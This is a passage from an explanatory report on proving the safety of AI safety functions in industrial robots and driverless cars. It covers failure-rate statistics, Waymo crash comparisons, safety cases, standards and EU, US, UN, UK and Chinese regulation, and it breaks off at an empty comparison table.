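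One missed image is also harmless if the network detects the person in the next one. Suppose the arm becomes dangerous only after five misses in a row. If misses were independent, the network could miss a person in one image out of 130 and still meet PL d. However, the arm might react 0.4 s later, so it would need about 1 m of extra separation from people.

But misses are not independent. A worker in a dark coat against a dark wall is almost as hard to see a tenth of a second later. If each miss has a 90% chance of leading to another, about two-thirds of runs of misses last for at least five images. New runs can then be allowed to begin in only about 4 of every 100 billion images, so waiting for five misses gains almost nothing.

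Runs also reduce how much engineers can learn from a test. A camera records a million images in 28 hours, but if the scene changes only every ten seconds, the recording contains about 10,000 separate situations. Even if the network makes no mistakes in any of them, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 situations at 95% confidence.

### Three million hours without a failure

If dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, engineers need a test so long that a machine failing at that rate would pass it only 5% of the time:

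e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = 3.0/λ

For the upper limit of PL d, T is about 3 million hours, which would take one machine 342 years or 1,000 machines 125 days. A single failure during the test raises the required test time to 4.7 million hours. For PL e, 1,000 machines would have to run for 3.4 years without a failure.

Even a machine whose true failure rate is half the permitted rate would probably fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of running for 3 million hours without a failure.

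The operating hours counted as evidence also have to resemble the machine's real work. An arm that runs all night in an empty building gives little evidence about how well it detects people. Somebody must notice every missed detection, including those that injure nobody, which usually takes a second sensor or a person reviewing the recordings. A software update may invalidate the hours already counted.

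Makers of conventional safety devices avoid most of this testing by calculating the failure rate instead. Suppose each of two channels fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and a daily self-test finds any failed channel. Both will fail independently on the same day only about twice in a billion hours. If 2% of failures disable both channels together, these shared failures occur once in 5 million hours. They therefore largely determine the function's failure rate, which puts it at PL d.

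Engineers can test a safety function for less time if they already have evidence that it is reliable. In a December 2025 discussion among safety specialists, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one researcher argued for combining operating experience with the confidence engineers already have from the precautions they take before building a vehicle. For example, engineers might be 90% sure that a function fails once in 10 million hours, with a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes it fail once in 100,000 hours. After 300,000 hours without a failure, they could be 99.4% sure that the flaw is absent. But a flaw that causes one failure in a million hours would have a 74% chance of causing none in that time, so the result depends heavily on which flaws the engineers considered.

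### How many miles a taxi has to drive

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

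Waymo's much larger fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, according to the company, and has almost certainly passed 275 million since. Its cars have also been involved in fatal crashes. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to *Data*, an Arizona news report on Waymo's crash figures. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

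The Waymo cars may not have been to blame, but the national death rate counts deaths regardless of fault. The required distance rises from 275 million miles with no deaths to 435 million with one and 578 million with two. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare death rates. The comparison would be imperfect anyway, because the national rate includes motorways and rural roads.

Proving an improvement takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% lower than human drivers' would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. At 200 million miles a year, that would take 55 years.

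*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for a 20% improvement, because the fleet would still have dozens of deaths, but it matters for a larger one. For an 80% safer fleet, the simplest version of Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 78 million miles, which must be too low because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million.

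### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they give usable results sooner. Waymo takes its crash data from the reports US regulators require and compares it with police records from the counties where it operates. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the injury figure for human drivers, assuming that 32% go unreported.

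The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, used a different method. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless cars from several companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They then compared Waymo's crashes from that group with police-reported crashes in the same cities. Their data end in December 2024.

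| Analysis and type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Waymo: any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues: reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues: injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

The two analyses count injuries and adjust for location differently, so their injury rates are more than a factor of two apart, but the relative reduction is almost the same in both. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

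Some of the detailed results are much less certain. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, but the Austin figure is based on only two crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than human drivers', but this is based on three crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower to almost four times as high. In Waymo's newer and larger data set, its cars had nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 that human drivers would have had.

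About half of the Waymo cars in the reportable crashes were empty, which reduces injuries without making the driving better. Waymo replies that airbags inflate even in empty cars, and that crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less frequent.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object to comparing Waymo's new, sensor-filled cars with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think Waymo's lower accident rate mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared its cars with newer human-driven ones. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than the newer cars and 92% fewer than the whole human-driven fleet, so the age of the cars seems to explain very little of the difference.

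The objection about distracted drivers is harder to answer. Streetsblog USA (2026), reporting on the IIHS study, called the human standard "way too low". The crash rate of sober, attentive drivers can't be calculated directly because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If their rate were half the human average, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to 64%. Teoh and colleagues also caution that crashing less often than human drivers does not make a fleet "safe".

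There is strong evidence that Waymo injures fewer people per mile on ordinary streets in these cities, but that evidence does not cover motorways. It also cannot be applied to another company's cars, because only Waymo publishes the mileage needed for the comparison. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

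### Repeated failures behind a good average

Waymo reports that its cars in Austin have had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and no serious injuries in 21 million miles. Its cars there have also illegally passed stopped school buses at least two dozen times.

A fleet can have good crash figures and still pass stopped school buses illegally, because most illegal passes injure nobody. Suppose a taxi meets a stopped school bus every 20,000 miles, passes it illegally one time in 40, and injures a child in one of every 5,000 illegal passes. Over 21 million miles, a fleet of these taxis would pass about 26 buses illegally and could expect 0.005 injuries, so its crash figures would not reveal the problem. At 10 billion miles a year, the same driving would injure two or three children annually.

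Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, but a driverless fleet runs the same software in every car, so every car can repeat the same mistake in the same situation. Waymo's repeated failures at construction sites also did not show up in its crash rate.

Counting failures per encounter reveals the problem much sooner. In this example, the taxi fails in 2.5% of its encounters with school buses. About 120 staged encounters without a mistake would show, at 95% confidence, that an improved version fails less often, but it is hard to know which situations to stage.

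Crash rates also don't show whether a car should have been more careful before a crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had stepped out from behind a tall SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США*, an article on the Ukrainian site bzh.life that cites TechCrunch, reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to 6 mph before impact. Waymo says a human driver would have reacted later and hit the child at about 14 mph.

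The federal regulator is examining whether the car took enough care, given the school, the other children and the double-parked cars. A car travelling at 16 mph and braking equally hard would have barely managed to stop in the same distance. This estimate is rough because the reported speeds are rounded, but it suggests that approaching slightly slower could have mattered as much as reacting fast.

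### Reducing the amount of testing

The most effective way to avoid the 3 million hours is to keep the network out of the safety function. In the palletising cell, the scanner and the safety PLC stop the arm regardless of the camera's output, so the company has to show that two conventional devices are reliable. Wan and colleagues set out the conditions under which this kind of argument still holds when the AI is changed. The AI can still affect how often the safety function is needed. If it swings the arm towards people ten times as often, a hidden fault in the scanner is more likely to hurt someone before a self-test finds it.

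When only a neural network can recognise a danger, designers can combine the network with a sensor that works differently. Suppose a camera system and a radar each miss one approaching person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million approaches. If the radar instead misses 5% of the people the camera misses, perhaps because they are behind a pallet, both miss the same person once in 20,000 approaches.

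Showing directly that the camera and radar together miss no more than one person in a million would take 3 million test approaches. Showing that each sensor alone misses no more than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 approaches, but would not show how often both miss the same person. To show that the radar misses fewer than 5% of the people the camera misses, engineers would need about 60 camera misses in which the radar detected the person every time. Collecting them would take around 60,000 approaches.

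A second sensor helps only if the software uses its data. In one case, Cruise's software never tracked a pedestrian's legs, although a side camera showed them.

Simulation can supply the hours quickly. A thousand computers, each running ten times faster than real time, simulate 3 million hours in 12.5 days. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

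Simulation results are only as reliable as the simulator. If it cannot reproduce steam on a lens, running it longer will not reveal failures caused by steam. The walking humanoid's filter, for example, eliminated violations in simulation but not on the real robot. Engineers therefore need to rerun real tests in the simulator and check that the sensor readings, braking distances and failures match.

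Engineers also need to know how common each situation is. Suppose they simulate a million cases of a person stepping out from behind a pallet and assume that this happens once in 1,000 hours. If it really happens once in 100 hours, their estimate of the failure rate will be ten times too low.

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the palletising cell, the main claim might be that the arm will not hit anyone at a harmful speed. That claim would depend on others about the scanner's detection, the PLC's response, the arm's stopping distance and the fence. Each needs its own evidence, such as a certificate or a measured stopping time.

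Waymo uses a safety case to decide before release whether a version of its software is safe enough, and later checks that decision against crash statistics. This order makes sense because the public should not have to share the road with the software for 275 million miles before anyone judges whether it is safe. But a safety case can become a way to justify a decision already made. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that this had happened with a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who wrote its safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe, and they missed the fire hazard. An independent reviewer should therefore look for evidence against each claim as well as for it.

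### Standards for AI and functional safety

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements for products to meet. It classifies AI systems by how directly they can affect safety. A network that decides when to stop a robot arm is part of the safety function. A network that plans the arm's path may affect only how often the safety function has to act, and a network that engineers have fully separated from the safety function cannot affect it.

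The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first, but the second needs additional methods, such as tests of how the system behaves on unfamiliar data. For the third, nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods. A large vision-language-action model inside a safety function would probably belong in the third class.

ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still a draft in 2025, so a buyer who sees it on a data sheet should ask which version the supplier used.

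ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and extends the car industry's existing safety standards. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI, manage the training and test data, analyse how the outputs could be wrong and keep monitoring the system in use. They must also argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The document is a publicly available specification, a provisional type that ISO reviews after three years.

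UL 4600, written mainly by Koopman, is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, now in its third edition (2023). It requires companies to write a safety case covering a list of topics, from sensor faults to maintenance, to have the case independently assessed, and to keep measuring whether its assumptions hold. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles, so two companies could both follow it and accept different levels of risk.

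None of these documents gives a formula for converting a network's test accuracy into a performance level. PAS 8800 and UL 4600 leave the developer to justify the target and the evidence, so the quality of the assessor is very important.

### An arm certified to work without a fence

A certificate for an AI-controlled machine can cover much less than the machine's advertising suggests. *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (Mantis Robotics, February 2026) calls the MR-1 the first fast industrial arm certified to work without a fence. The arm lifts 5 kg, reaches 900 mm and moves at up to 10 m/s. Its built-in sensors measure the distance to nearby objects, and it changes its speed as those objects approach.

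The testing company SGS Fimko certified the arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, with all safety features at PL d. The certified safety functions include detecting approaching objects, for which factories usually have to add a separate scanner.

Mantis Robotics credits the arm's performance to "Physical AI" but does not say whether the certified functions use learned software. Distance sensors can detect an approaching object without recognising it as a person, so a conventional program could perform these functions. The certificate is therefore not evidence that a neural network has reached PL d.

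The certificate also covers only the robot, not the finished installation. If the arm holds a sharp blade, or a cabinet blocks the robot's sensors, the integrator has to assess the result.

PL d also doesn't mean the arm can work at 10 m/s beside a person. At that speed it covers 1 m in a tenth of a second, more than its own reach, so it must slow down before anyone gets close. The integrator needs the detection range, reaction time and stopping distance to work out when it must start slowing, but the announcement includes none of them. A performance level limits how often the detection system breaks down, but a working system might still miss a person's thin arm in a dark sleeve, so the integrator should test for that.

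Having more safety functions does not make a robot safer. The company advertises 47, compared with 17 on the most common robots, but PL d limits the failure rate of each function separately. If all 47 were independent and failed at the highest rate PL d allows, one of them would fail dangerously about every 2.4 years of continuous operation. In practice they probably share hardware, and many would not be needed at the same time. A buyer should ask which functions protect a person in the planned installation, and what their combined failure rate is.

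## Legal requirements for machinery and driverless vehicles

A company that sells a warehouse robot in the European Union must declare that the robot complies with the law, and for some AI safety functions an independent body must check that claim first. In the United States, no agency approves warehouse robots before sale. The rules for driverless cars differ similarly. The EU, the UK and Japan approve vehicle designs before sale, while US federal law lets manufacturers certify their own.

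### The EU machinery rules from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace-safety agency, EU-OSHA.

The regulation sets safety goals and leaves the design to the manufacturer (Mahler, 2024, *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*). If the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, which is a European standard the Commission has officially recognised for this purpose, its machine is presumed to meet the goals that standard covers. The manufacturer then declares conformity and attaches the CE mark. An independent organisation designated to do such checks, called a notified body, may first have to assess higher-risk products.

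The law may treat a company other than the robot's builder as the manufacturer. An arm without a gripper or a task is usually "partly completed machinery", because it cannot do a specific job by itself. An integrator that combines the arm, gripper, fence and control system into a working cell therefore normally has to declare the whole cell safe. A factory that builds a cell for its own use has the same duty.

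### When an outside body has to check the AI

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories that always need a notified body. Four are conventional products such as vehicle lifts. The other two concern AI:

- safety components, sold separately, with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions";
- machines with such a system built in, if nobody has sold the system separately.

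These categories are on a list called Part A. Part B covers other higher-risk products, including conventional devices that detect people, such as laser scanners. A manufacturer can certify a Part B product itself if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body. Most other machines, including ordinary robot arms and warehouse robots, are on neither list, so their manufacturers can certify them without outside help.

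Both AI categories depend on whether the AI performs a safety function. A vision-language-action model that only picks up brackets does not perform one, so it does not put a robot in Part A, even though it chooses every movement. If a neural network replaces the scanner that stops the robot when people come near, the robot may need assessment by a notified body. The law therefore gives manufacturers a reason to keep AI out of safety functions, which also makes it easier to prove the robot safe. A humanoid is harder to classify, because if it can stop safely only while learned software keeps it upright, that software arguably performs a safety function.

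A notified body that certifies a machine's built-in AI system assesses only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), guidance that these bodies have agreed among themselves. The manufacturer remains responsible for the rest of the machine, such as the brakes. But whether the AI system recognises people quickly enough depends on the machine's speed and brakes, so the notified body and the manufacturer have to use the same figures for reaction time and stopping distance.

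Certificates are valid for at most five years from the date of issue. Manufacturers can obtain one before January 2027 but cannot use it until then, so a certificate issued on 1 June 2026 is unusable for nearly eight months of its validity period.

### The dispute over "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Most neural networks in machines learn during development and stay fixed afterwards, and lawyers and engineers disagree about whether such a network counts as self-evolving.

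The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) argues that it does. In its view, the regulation covers behaviour that comes from learning, whenever that learning took place, because a frozen network can still react unpredictably to new situations. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it would benefit if more products needed them.

The wording favours a narrower reading, in which not every trained network counts as self-evolving. The categories mention both "self-evolving behaviour" and "machine learning approaches", and *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French engineering reference Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats these as two separate properties. If every trained network were self-evolving, "self-evolving behaviour" would add almost nothing to "machine learning approaches".

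The purpose of the list supports Intertek's reading, which includes frozen networks. Part A is for products with a serious potential risk where, for example, harmonised standards are missing or existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain. Both problems affect frozen networks. The regulation also forbids hazardous changes to safety settings, so few manufacturers would use a network that keeps learning to control an emergency stop. If the two AI categories covered only networks that keep learning, they would be almost empty.

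The table shows what each reading would mean for a frozen network, based on the wording of the two lists. No court has ruled on the question.

| Product | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person-detecting camera sold as a separate safety component | Notified body | Notified body until harmonised standards cover the AI, then possibly the manufacturer alone |
| Warehouse robot with the same network built in | Notified body, for the network only | Manufacturer alone |
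| Warehouse robot that uses AI only to plan its route | Manufacturer alone | Manufacturer alone |

The dispute therefore matters most for the robot with a built-in network. Until the Commission takes a position, the robot's manufacturer would be wise to plan for a notified body. If it wrongly assumes that it needs no certificate, it could have to stop sales after robots have reached customers.

Official guidance is late. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (draft minutes, April 2026) recorded concerns that existing standards only partly cover the new requirements and that guidance on AI was still pending. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an update by a company that sells compliance software, reports that the expert group approved four chapters of the official guide on 5 November. None of them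 covers AI safety functions, on which the drafting group had not fully agreed, and the chapter on autonomous mobile machines was unfinished. The official guide will not be legally binding.

Trade associations for construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and material handling asked the EU to postpone the two AI categories, according to IBF Solutions. Their request is understandable, since a manufacturer has to book a notified body without being sure it needs one. But postponing the categories would have let manufacturers sell robots with learned safety functions without an outside check, while few of them have experience proving such functions reliable.

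### Records of safety decisions

For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the Machinery Regulation requires software-based safety systems to be able to record data about their safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. A separate rule for control systems requires a log of interventions and of uploaded versions of the safety software, available for five years after each upload. Both records exist only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies, so the regulation does not by itself give an injured worker access to them.

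The rule does not specify which data to record either. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary by the European farm-machinery association, interprets the rule as requiring storage every time the software makes a decision. A network that checks for people ten times a second makes 315 million decisions in a year of continuous operation. At 50 bytes each, the results would take up about 16 GB, which fits on a cheap memory card. With a 100 kB image for each decision, the record would take up about 32 TB per robot, or 1,600 TB for a fleet of 50.

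Keeping images only from the seconds around each stop triggered by the network would save space, but the robot would then have no image of the network's most dangerous mistake, missing a person, because the network does not stop the robot when that happens. It would be better to also save images whenever another sensor, such as a scanner or bumper, stops the robot while the network reports a clear path. A random sample of ordinary images would help an investigator find out whether the network had missed people without anyone noticing.

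### Supervising autonomous mobile machines

The regulation has specific rules for mobile machines that work without an operator's continuous involvement, such as warehouse robots. According to CEMA, these machines must travel safely within a defined area, using either physical borders or obstacle detection.

Where relevant, the machine also needs a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation and warns of dangerous situations. The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor may start or move it only if they can see its working area, directly or on a screen, and its protective devices are working. The machine may not operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

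The rule about starting would help prevent accidents like the one in which a robot restarted after a worker cleaned its sensor. But the rule also means that if a warehouse supervises all 50 of its robots through one server and the server fails, all 50 have to stop, possibly in escape routes. A second server would make this less likely.

The regulation sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor. One person can hardly have a "complete and accurate" view of 50 robots at once, but could check a single robot before restarting it. The manufacturer therefore has to decide what information the supervisor needs and when. Driving a robot remotely to finish a job goes beyond the supervisory function, so a manufacturer that offers it would also have to meet the general rules for remote controls.

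### The 2026 amendment

Until July 2026, an AI safety function in a machine faced two sets of EU rules. One was the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which sets requirements for "high-risk" systems on matters such as training data, human oversight and accuracy. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system in a regulated product as high-risk if it is a safety component or a product in its own right, and if the product must face enhanced scrutiny before sale.

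One example of a safety component in the guidelines is a camera system that detects people in a robot cell and stops the robot. Authorities may consider an AI system's instructions, technical documents and advertising when deciding whether it is meant for safety. A supplier that advertises its camera as protecting workers would therefore find it hard to convince regulators that the camera only improves productivity. A system with another purpose can also be a safety component if its failure would endanger someone.

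The draft also treats Part B products as subject to enhanced scrutiny, even where manufacturers may certify the products themselves. On that reading, a person-detecting camera sold separately would be high-risk whether or not its frozen network counts as self-evolving.

The EU's AI Act lists product laws in two groups. Its high-risk requirements apply directly to the first group. Only a few of its articles apply to the second, which already included cars, and the detailed requirements come through the law for each product. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved machinery into the second group from 27 July 2026.

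The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given to it by Parliament and the Council. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements for:

- risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity;
- the manufacturer's quality management;
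- automatic logs;
- monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend this to four. The Commission could therefore adopt the rules as late as spring 2028 and still meet the deadline, leaving manufacturers only weeks between the final text and its application. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on relevant standards that the EU has recognised under the AI Act, if there are any.

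From January 2027 to August 2028, the Machinery Regulation will apply without these detailed AI requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe, stresses that the existing safety requirements apply in full during this time. A robot with a defective person detector would still be illegal, but a notified body would have less detailed guidance for judging, for instance, whether the training images included enough people in dark clothing.

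The amendment also left the 2025 guidance for notified bodies partly out of date. It allows them to check machinery AI against the AI Act's requirements, but the article it relies on no longer applies directly to machines. The notified bodies will probably have to revise the guidance once the delegated acts are ready.

### What industry and the unions wanted

VDMA, the German machine builders' association, wanted to avoid regulation by two laws at once. Its deputy director, Hartmut Rauen, said the AI Act was causing uncertainty and delaying the use of industrial AI, according to PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. In a separate paper, VDMA proposed that high-risk status alone should not require a manufacturer to use a notified body. The amendment largely met the demand to avoid double regulation, because a manufacturer should now need only one assessment.

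The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) criticised the wider package of digital reforms as deregulation. For machinery, much depends on the delegated acts. EUROGIP says the legislators aim to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, but that the outcome will depend on the precise text.

Workers have already lost one protection in the move. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. That article no longer applies to a system that is high-risk only because it is part of a machine, and it is not among the requirements the Commission must carry over. Other EU law still requires employers to consult workers about the safety effects of new technology, but the specific duty to tell them about the AI would have been easier to enforce.

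The unions may still influence how authorities interpret the rules. The European Commission planned to invite the ETUC, the industry federation Orgalim and the consumer body ANEC to help steer the official guide.

### Machinery in the United States

American law puts most of the responsibility on the employer that uses the robot. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on general rules, such as those that require employers to guard dangerous machines and isolate their power during maintenance. Where no specific rule applies, it can use the "general duty clause" of the Occupational Safety and Health Act.

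To prove a violation of that clause, OSHA has to show four things:

1. The employer failed to remove a hazard to which its workers were exposed.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard was causing, or likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
4. The employer had a feasible way to remove or greatly reduce it.

Voluntary standards are important for the second and fourth points. If an unfenced robot arm hits a worker, OSHA can use the American version of ISO 10218 as evidence that the industry knew about the danger and had a solution. OSHA would find this harder with a humanoid, because the planned international standard is not due until 2028. The danger that a 90 kg robot might fall on someone is obvious, but an employer could dispute which remedy was feasible. The employer could hardly argue that a cage was infeasible if another company already used one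 for the same work.

An American factory can therefore install a new AI safety function without waiting for a notified body or an official guide. Large buyers' contracts often require compliance with voluntary standards, which provides some control before installation. A small warehouse that buys a cheap robot may have no such contract, and OSHA may learn of a problem only after somebody is hurt.

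### The UN rules for driverless cars

The Machinery Regulation does not cover cars. The most important international rules for them come from a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which adopted two matching texts on automated driving in June 2026. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals, such as EU members, Japan and the UK. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and it can also work in countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

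GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed global regulation, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describe the main requirements:

- **Safety management system.** The manufacturer needs an audited set of procedures for managing safety throughout the system's life, from design to use on the road.
- **Testing.** It has to combine simulation, test tracks and public roads, and show that its simulations are credible.
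- **Safety case.** This has to show that the system can perform the whole driving task safely.
- **Monitoring.** After deployment, it has to keep measuring the system's performance and report on it.
- **Data storage.** The vehicle must record safety-relevant data for later examination.

An audit of procedures and an assessment of the safety case can find different faults. In the Cruise crash, auditors might have asked who decided that a car should pull over after a collision, and whether anyone had considered a person trapped underneath. They would not have discovered that the software lost track of the pedestrian's legs. Testers might have found that fault if they had thought to use a partly hidden dummy.

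The system must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver, a stricter standard than the average driver used in the crash comparisons above.

An assessor can also apply the standard to a single situation. In a case like Waymo's Santa Monica crash, the assessor could ask whether a careful driver would have approached the school more slowly, even if the fleet's crash record was good. But the standard has no numerical threshold, so two authorities could disagree about whether the same car meets it.

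The UN rules also bar systems that modify themselves while driving. A taxi can collect training data, but it cannot change its own software on the road, where nobody could test the new version first. A neural network that stays fixed while driving is allowed, and the authority assesses it with the rest of the driving system. Carmakers avoid the machinery sector's argument about the word "self-evolving" because their automated driving systems need approval under Regulation 185 however that word is defined.

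UN News reported that the new rules would enter into force in about a month. That seems too early for Regulation 185, because the treaty it was made under normally gives governments six months to object. A country that voted for the global regulation has to submit it to its own legislative or regulatory process, but may still decide not to adopt it.

### Approval before sale or self-certification

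Under Regulation 185, a government's approval authority examines the evidence before the manufacturer can sell the vehicle. Other countries that apply the regulation then accept the approval. This works well for brakes, which perform much the same in every country. Driving depends more on local signs, laws and habits, so a system shown to drive safely in Munich may not drive safely in Naples.

The quality of the authority that first approves a vehicle is therefore very important. At a meeting in January, Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also apply to countries that only receive approved vehicles. The UK replied that they apply only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A country with no specialists of its own may have to rely on another country's judgement of a complicated safety case.

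In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards. These cover brakes, lights and crash protection, among other things, but none sets a minimum level of driving ability for software. A company can therefore put its driving system in a car that already meets the standards without asking NHTSA to approve the system. A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption, which normally covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year.

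NHTSA acts mostly after vehicles are on the road. It requires crash reports, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls. This lets companies deploy earlier, but it exposes the public to faults that an outside assessor might have found. For example, a regulator with the power to approve Waymo's system could have asked for results from staged tests with stopped school buses before service began in Austin.

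Approval does not guarantee safety, because assessors can overlook problems. Baidu's taxis in Wuhan had official permission to operate, and a single fault still stopped more than 100 of them. The strongest part of the UN approach is that it combines approval with monitoring, which can reveal problems the assessors missed.

The federal government's strategy of September 2026 does not by itself change the American system, because NHTSA can add or amend a safety standard only through formal rulemaking. American officials helped write the global regulation, and in January the US representative said the country intended to publish the draft for public comment. If the United States adopts it, manufacturers could have to prepare a safety case while still certifying compliance themselves.

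### California and Texas

States decide whether and how driverless cars may operate on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. The DMV can also restrict a permit, as it did when it stopped Waymo's driverless cars from using freeways.

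California's rules of April 2026 require operators to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The ordinary queue for remote assistance can grow very long in a citywide power cut, so a company can meet this limit reliably only if these calls go to a separate line with its own staff. The person who answers must also be able to get the car moved.

California gives fleets two minutes to leave or avoid an area after an official message. At 25 mph, a car covers 0.8 miles in that time, enough to get out of most emergency areas. In 5 mph traffic it covers only 880 feet, and a car boxed in by fire engines cannot leave at all. The rule works best for keeping out cars that are not already inside, so officials should send the message early and define a large area. California's requirements will change again in July 2028, when another state law, SB 1246, takes effect.

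Texas long allowed driverless cars with few conditions and prevented cities from making their own rules. Since May 2026, a 2025 law, SB 2807, has required companies to get authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department to operate driverless vehicles commercially. A company must state that its vehicles can obey traffic laws, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the automated system fails. It must also give the state a plan that tells emergency services how to deal with the vehicles.

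Texas relies on the company's own statement and does not test how well the cars drive. The department's main power is to suspend or restrict an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. A company could therefore meet Texas's formal requirements with much less evidence than an approval authority would expect under the UN rules.

### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard very similar to the UN's, requiring self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The act separates approval of the vehicle from responsibility for how it drives, which a company must take for each authorised vehicle. A vehicle that travels without a responsible person on board also needs a licensed operator. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, a permit scheme covers pilot taxi and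 bus services, and local licensing authorities must agree before taxi-like services can start.

Northern Ireland follows many EU product rules for machinery. The new AI requirements for machines will apply there directly, according to a memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. A manufacturer that sells the same warehouse robot in Belfast and Birmingham may therefore face different AI requirements in the two cities from August 2028.

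In China, national ministries regulate the vehicles, while cities issue permits that determine where robotaxis may operate. Since late 2023, the ministries have let selected carmakers test highly automated vehicles on public roads. In January 2026, China's representative at the UN talks described a national regulation based on the draft global rules, with additional and more detailed provisions. A carmaker could therefore probably reuse much of a safety case prepared for Europe, but would have to meet further Chinese requirements.

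### Who approves an AI safety function

The table compares two systems, a neural network that stops a warehouse robot for people and the software that makes a robotaxi brake for pedestrians. In both, the network is built into the machine and no longer learns.

| Function and place | Who must approve it | On what evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
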